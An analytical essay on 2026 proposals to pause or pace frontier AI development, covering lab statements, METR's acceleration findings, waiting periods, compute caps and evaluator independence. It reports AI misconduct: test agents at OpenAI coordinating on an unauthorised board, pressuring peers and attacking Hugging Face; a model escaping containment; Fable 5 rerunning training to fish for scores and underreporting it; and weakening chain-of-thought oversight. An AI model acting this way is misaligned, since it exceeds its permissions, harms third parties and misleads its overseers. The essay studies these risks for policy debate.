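OpenAI's pause in August was also a small test of Anthropic's June statement. A leading rival had stopped some of its training, and Anthropic did not announce that it would do the same. This broke no promise, because OpenAI's halt was partial, nobody outside could verify it, and the other frontier labs had not joined. But it shows how much would have to happen before the June statement required anything of Anthropic.

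The halts also weaken the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its rule in February. It had argued that stopping alone makes little sense while competitors race ahead, yet within six months it had stopped some training alone. The likely explanation is that the halts were a much smaller setback than the rule could have been. A lab with a lead of several months can shut down its riskiest environments for a few weeks without falling behind, but the 2023 rule could have kept Anthropic from training a new model until the safeguards were ready. The events of summer 2026 did not show whether either company would accept a delay of that kind.

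Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that by the end of November Amodei was calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", even as he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. His assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI is also a stopping rule, but it depends only on the company changing its mind, and he did not specify what evidence would cause that.

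## The argument for pacing the frontier

Under pacing, unlike a pause, companies would keep training new models, but more slowly, with more time to make each one safe. Employees of the leading labs used the word at the top of their joint statement in July 2026. Amodei used it in September and asked for considerably more than the statement had.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is only a few sentences long. It warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. It also says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

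Besides Amodei, the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, with 546 signers at Anthropic (about 10% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Many other employees may not have seen the statement by then, so the low shares aren't evidence of opposition, but the idea was clearly most popular at Anthropic.

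Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the risk could all sign it. The vagueness probably attracted more signatures, but it also makes it unclear whether each signer wants a slowdown now, later or only in an emergency.

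### What Amodei added

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities in general, whereas the July statement was about automated AI development. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expected progress to "still seem fast". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

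He argues that AI is speeding up its own development and that recent incidents show alignment falling behind. He says researchers could make good use of extra time with today's models, unlike those of 2023, and that a coordinated slowdown would let the leaders keep their lead. In November he added that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Someone who accepted all of his argument except that last point would call for a pause.

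### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does much of the work of developing AI. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and that OpenAI reported in early September that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked.

These figures measure how much work AI does, which can grow much faster than progress. A thousand agent-days spent tidying code might not bring the next model forward by a day. The labs' numbers are also hard to compare. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, yet the company's figure for May was "more than 80%" of its new code. The two figures were presumably calculated differently. METR (2026), the independent testing group, reviewed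 an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

Better evidence came two months after Amodei's essay, when METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access to its internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic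 has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic said it removed details that could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible for a company that wants slower progress, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment for a premise that Anthropic's whole argument depends on.

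The best evidence on the other side comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, cut them off from the internet and asked them to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the human solution.

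Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote at the time that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. Two newer models already had information about the human method but still couldn't match its result.

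This result comes from one task and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. But METR found a similar weakness in its November capability tests. The length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling every four months, mostly on work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

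The two sets of findings are compatible. If AI did half the work of developing a model instantly, and people did the other half at their old speed, development would go twice as fast, even if the AI never had an original idea. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, which would probably include choosing what to research. Amodei's premise is therefore well supported if it means that AI has roughly doubled the pace. The evidence that AI will soon do the research by itself is much weaker. He can justify slowing down without that stronger claim, but some of his urgency depends on it.

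### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents, which were supposed to work alone. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their assignments. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

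The way the agents organised themselves alarmed people more than the damage did. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* how agents that nobody had set up as a team put aside their own tasks, divided up the work and often acted purely to help one another. Some pressured others to join. More than 90% of the agents using the board during the attack took part in it, although most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed only after the attack.

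Amodei concludes that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He also forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it hasn't been tested yet, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at those dates.

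A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had asked these agents to practise hacking, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems, and the incident was a security failure to be fixed with better controls. Working controls would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but would not have changed how they behave when they can get out. Researchers told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Another OpenAI model escaped in September, after the company had tightened its security.

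The claim that alignment is falling further behind describes a trend, so one incident can't establish it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offers better evidence. Labs supervise their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less effective. Greenblatt's main conclusion from the investigation was that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what a swarm of agents is trying to do. If capabilities are growing at twice their old rate while one of the main methods of supervision gets worse, the gap between capabilities and alignment is widening.

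### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense, because the models of the day could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used it for alignment.

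He is probably right about alignment research, but extra time can be useful for other reasons. The July statement says that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development, and governments could have started building those tools in 2023, however weak the models were. Amodei values extra time now partly because it would let the public debate how society should use AI.

Several of the research problems are fairly specific. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement said that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do what someone asked, from value alignment, in which it also has good values, which it needs to apply in situations its training never covered. He thinks value alignment is more important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show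 why, since they were hardworking and cooperative but should not have been there. Researchers also need ways to supervise thousands of agents at once, and a replacement for chains of thought if these stop being informative.

Most plans rely on AI to do much of this work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, treats automated alignment research as a core part of the case, because safety progress takes time and AI could fit more of it into each month. Claude agents at Anthropic have already closed 97% of a performance gap on an alignment problem, which is some evidence for this. But Epoch AI's result is a serious warning. If a model exaggerates how well a new training method works, people waste some money and find out when they try to use it, whereas with a new safety method they may find out only after relying on it. People would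 have to check the work carefully, which limits how much time AI could save.

The benefit of an extra year or two would depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In the table, safety research is assumed to remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk left after two years | Time to remove 90% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% of the original | 22 years |
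| 30% | 49% | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 25% | 3.3 years |

For two more years to "greatly reduce" the risk, as Amodei hopes, research would have to progress at roughly the rate in the second or third row. Even then, a good deal of risk would remain. Nobody has measured the rate, and much of the disagreement over how long a slowdown should last comes from different guesses about it.

### Would the leaders keep their lead?

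Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time without sacrificing the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. This is true almost by definition if every competitor slows down equally, but it stops being true if a serious competitor doesn't take part.

Suppose the companies in the agreement are eight months ahead of one outside it, and they halve their speed. The outsider, still going at full speed, catches up after 16 months, when the slower companies are eight months behind where they would have been. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the outsider takes 32 months to catch up, but the delay is still eight months. However gently they slow down, the delay they gain before the outsider catches up can't exceed their original lead. The outsider might take longer if it depends on copying the leaders, since it would have less to copy.

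Amodei wants an extra year or two, so he needs either a lead of that length or an agreement that covers everyone close behind. His plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". Critics who want a longer slowdown consider this coordination the most important step.

### The case for a full stop

The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI development might unfold, wants a pause before negotiations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as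 slowly as they could without losing. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a longer plan for delaying superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He welcomes Amodei's proposals but considers them a first step.

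In November Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. None of these rules out the temporary, joint pause that Lifland wants. The first is a reason not to stop alone. The second applies to any delay, including Amodei's own, but more strongly to a long one. The third is compatible with Lifland's view, since he also hopes that people will eventually build AI safely and wants to wait until they know how.

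Amodei's gold mine comparison also creates a difficulty for him, because if researchers can learn almost endlessly from current models, they could study them for years without anyone training a more capable one. Anthropic's best answer, which it gave in 2023, is that some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, so researchers who study only today's models might solve the wrong problems. That is a good reason to resume training more capable models eventually, but it doesn't show that researchers have so little left to learn from today's models that they need new ones already.

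The objection about feasibility is stronger. Nobody has shown how to verify a worldwide stop, and a government might refuse to negotiate. Under Lifland's plan, development would resume if talks failed, but America could by then have lost some of its lead. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the July statement but opposes stopping, and worries about "endless unachievable gates". A pause conditional on high confidence in safety could last a very long time if the standard of proof kept rising.

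### The view that the danger is overstated

Many people think even pacing is an overreaction. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, the models that are supposedly about to automate AI research can't design a useful test, and the worst scenarios involve abilities that no system has yet shown. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tests, said he wasn't surprised that models do badly on them. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects a commercial motive and suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

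Delay would also lead to preventable deaths, which is a strong argument against it for anyone who thinks the risk is small. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The sceptics' position is coherent, but the evidence from 2026 has made it harder to defend. Their best point is that models still lack judgment, but the agents at OpenAI didn't need good judgment to break into another company. Pachocki argues that an AI can be very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. The case for a modest slowdown depends on a reasonable chance that capabilities will keep growing faster than the means of supervising them, and on some confidence that the extra time would help. It doesn't depend on Amodei's forecast about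 the internet coming true.

### How other lab leaders responded

OpenAI's leaders had moved in the same direction before Amodei published his essay. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" and that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were necessary. In one respect this went further than Amodei, whose only unilateral commitment in September was to admit outside evaluators, although Pachocki didn't specify what would make withholding necessary. He also said OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent. OpenAI is therefore deliberately developing the ability that worries him most, hoping it will also solve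 the problem.

*Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that by 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. A few days earlier, a researcher had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei's essay the day it came out and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it.

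*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk backed the call too. His company had been conspicuously missing from the July statement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has supported having the ability to slow down, which is closer to the July request than to Amodei's.

Altman's position had diverged from Amodei's by the end of November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on the day Amodei called for a speed limit, Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. Those limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Altman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A speed limit applies to the next model, however far it is from superintelligence, while Altman's ceiling would let companies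 go as fast as they like until they reached it. He hasn't said how to measure where that ceiling is.

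## The proposed measures and how much they would slow AI down

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. The table lists the duties under each one, mostly from passages Lifland quotes.

| Principle | Who acts | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Frontier labs | Assess the risks from a model's alignment, monitoring and security, and disclose serious incidents | Each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally |
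| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license | Test frontier models; the government may block a release, a training run or internal use | Blocking applies if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier labs | Give outside experts roughly an employee's access | Continuously |
| Speed limit | Frontier labs, though an agency may lengthen the wait | Keep a much more capable new model out of work on its successors | For the first 60 to 90 days |
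| Pacing | The government | Block the training or use of models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities | When a model reaches a set level of capability |

In June, Amodei proposed that the government block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The main change in the November principles is that they also cover training and internal use, which matter more than release for recursive self-improvement.

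Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains more of the detail that a law would need. It limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The Decoder reports that companies would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

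The power to block a model is the strongest part of the plan and the hardest to define. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would have to predict that harm before the model was released, so the thresholds are less precise than they look. Amodei wants a well-defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would rather the government make them than the companies.

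Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, although an earlier Anthropic draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

### How a waiting period works

Suppose a lab does its research with Model A and finishes training a much better Model B on 1 March. A 60-day waiting period would work like this:

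1. From 1 March, the lab may test Model B but may not use it to write code or design experiments for Model C.
2. Work on Model C continues with the help of Model A.
3. Staff and outside evaluators have until 30 April to look for problems in Model B.
4. On 30 April the lab may start using Model B for research, unless the agency has lengthened the wait.
5. When the lab finishes Model C, a new wait begins.

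Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. But if the rule applied only to the lab's own staff, the lab could sell Model B during the wait, and a rival could use it for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post by Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean, distinguishes such "internal-only" waits from uniform ones that also cover outside users.

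Unlike in the example, labs save many versions of a model during training, and a lab could try to avoid the rule by making a long series of small upgrades. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the lab send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version it wants to use, which would start that version's waiting period. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small upgrades would eventually produce a covered version. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

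The lab could keep training a version during its wait. annawang thinks a ban on further training would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

### How long the delays would be

The AI Futures Project put Amodei's proposals into its computer model of how AI might take over AI research. These are its median estimates.

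| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland also modelled the company's decision to start pretraining its next model six weeks late. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He estimates that the late start will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because researchers will keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run will start with better algorithms.

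In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same computer model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

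It may seem odd that a 60-day wait could cause a 126-day delay. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI does all the research, progress is proportional to the ability of the models in use, and ability doubles every four months without a wait. If g₀ is the original growth rate and w the length of the wait, the new growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−gw)

With a two-month wait, ability doubles about every 5.2 months, and an eightfold improvement takes 15.7 months instead of 12, a delay of about 3.7 months. The delay is longer than the wait because the lab is always working with an older model and loses some time at every stage. With a 14-day wait, the same improvement takes about four weeks longer. These results are close to the published ones partly by luck, since the choice of an eightfold improvement is arbitrary.

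The calculation also suggests that the delay doesn't depend much on how fast AI is improving. If ability doubled only every eight months, the two-month wait would delay AI by 3.9 months instead of 3.7. The delay depends more on how far AI has to improve and on how much of the research people still do, because a wait doesn't slow people down.

The AI Futures Project's estimates assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout the automation of AI research. Both sets of figures are medians from wide ranges.

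They also depend on a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They chose an earlier date after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and warned that their quick update might contain errors. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given full automation only a 50% chance before 2029.

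ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model in which AI improves six times more slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value. That change moves the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is about five times the delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. So the forecast dates are very uncertain, but the estimate that a 60-day wait would buy a few months is probably sturdier.

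Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that labs do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

### Capping computing power or requiring evidence of safety

Lifland's group prefers to limit the computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish each category's share of computing power. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a limit, the lab would move most of the research share to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January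 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year.

That is much longer than any delay in the table, and it matches the lower end of what Amodei wants. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They also say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

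Cheating would be the main difficulty. A lab could rent chips elsewhere, or label capabilities research as safety research, and some projects are both. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think that with stronger auditing, the error could be about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allowed.

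Amodei prefers limits tied to evidence of safety. Under his pacing principle, a lab could train a more capable model once it had improved its safety and security to match. This approach targets the danger directly and rewards labs for solving problems, whereas a cap treats careful and reckless labs alike. It would also give labs a reason to choose safer methods, even less efficient ones.

Lifland and his colleagues agreed in August that a limit on risk would be ideal, if outside assessors could enforce it well. They gave the example of requiring a company to pose less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company just under that limit would still pose a risk of more than 11% over a year. The larger problem is that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a month from one of 0.1%, so whether a company complied would depend on the assessor's judgment. The group warned that such a system would be more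 vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. By the end of November, Lifland was arguing against relying on such a system for now.

A waiting period has some of the advantages of both. An auditor can count the days without judging whether a model is safe, and the lab has time to investigate its safety. elifland and romeo rate computing caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They think a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits, and they would ideally combine the two. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers restrictions on the internal use of new models, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

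For the next year or so, a cap looks like the stronger measure, because auditors can measure chip use more easily than safety. Companies would still have to accept a very intrusive audit. Anthropic has taken a small step toward such an audit by publishing a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Why training compute is a poor gauge of progress

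Policymakers often use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of how capable the model is. It is easy to state in a law, and Anthropic's June framework uses it to define which models the rules cover.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a good reason not to rely on a limit on training operations. He disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level would not have covered them. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic's own threshold of 10^25 is lower, but if the number of operations needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 in 2026 could be matched with fewer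 than 10^25 by about 2029.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The post's author worries that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters would miss dangerous work on smaller ones. Another reader pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

Kaplan's disclosure is less of a problem for a cap on research computing than for a threshold on a single training run, which doesn't account for what the lab learned beforehand. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use chips, so a cap would limit all of that work.

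Pachocki, of OpenAI, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Better models have lower loss. Under his plan, labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Unlike training compute, loss takes account of better algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, though it did not base this on loss alone. The figures are for different companies, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of measure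 could decide whether a lab appears to be breaking the speed limit.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capabilities index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab that had reached its loss limit could put more effort into that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit rose.

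### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

Someone has to check that labs obey each of these limits. In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work, he thinks they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

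Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard.

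Both organisations have partial answers. METR disclosed the ties and lets readers judge them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the lab they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic's June framework proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a lab couldn't pick the most lenient one.

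An assignment system would address much of the concern behind Karpf's comparison to Arthur Andersen, but none exists yet. Neither organisation's answer covers evaluators who hope to work later for the lab they evaluate. Barring them from joining it for a few years would help.

Anthropic has so far brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has several thousand employees, so Gyges's concern about staffing is fair. The company can require METR to remove non-public information from its reports, as it did with the November assessment.

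However, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR could also say whether its findings depended on that material, and it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn confidential, but they report to an agency that can act on it.

The November assessment shows that METR can learn things outsiders can't. It doesn't show whether METR would be a good check on Anthropic in a dispute, because its main finding, that AI is speeding up AI research, supported what Anthropic's leaders were already saying. A better test would be for METR to publish, over Anthropic's objections, a report that the company had broken one of its own safety rules.

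### What Anthropic has adopted

The table lists Anthropic's voluntary steps, mostly from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 | Can Anthropic reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff have access | Yes |
| Waiting period | 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier; Anthropic may lengthen it | Yes |
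| Later pretraining | Moved from November to January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied | Yes, though it can't regain the weeks already lost |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | In force until Anthropic improves the programs that detect misuse | Yes, and Anthropic decides when they are good enough |
| More staff on safety and security | Dozens moved earlier, and more than 100 are moving now | Yes |
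| Security repairs | More than 18,000 problems fixed | No |
| Figures on AI's share of research, oversight of agents and computing use | First snapshot published | It could stop publishing them |

Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time, but no law currently requires Anthropic to stick to any of them. In February the company withdrew a more important promise, its commitment to pause. Investors might sue if it lied about following these policies, but it could announce a change and stop following them.

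The pretraining delay is the hardest measure to judge from outside. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another expected an employee to expose the company if the delay was fake. A third cited the staff moves as evidence that Anthropic was making real sacrifices. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the original training schedule with the new one.

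Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its commercial lead by releasing a model late while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extends one of these steps to Anthropic's rivals. According to Anthropic, the signers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is also voluntary, and outside auditors may have far less access than employees do. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen will fit the accord at least as well as it fits METR.

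## Slowing down alone and slowing down together

When Anthropic asked in June for the option to pause, it also explained why it would not stop alone. It wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation it thought was missing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees and points out that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter, but no lab paused as a result.

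The claim is slightly too strong, because a pause by the leader also delays the frontier until the second lab catches up. After that, the second lab sets the pace, and if it is less careful than the first, the world may be worse off. The outcome depends largely on whether the second lab would want to keep advancing.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two equally matched labs, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, including money, prestige and survival. A's result is listed first.

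| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

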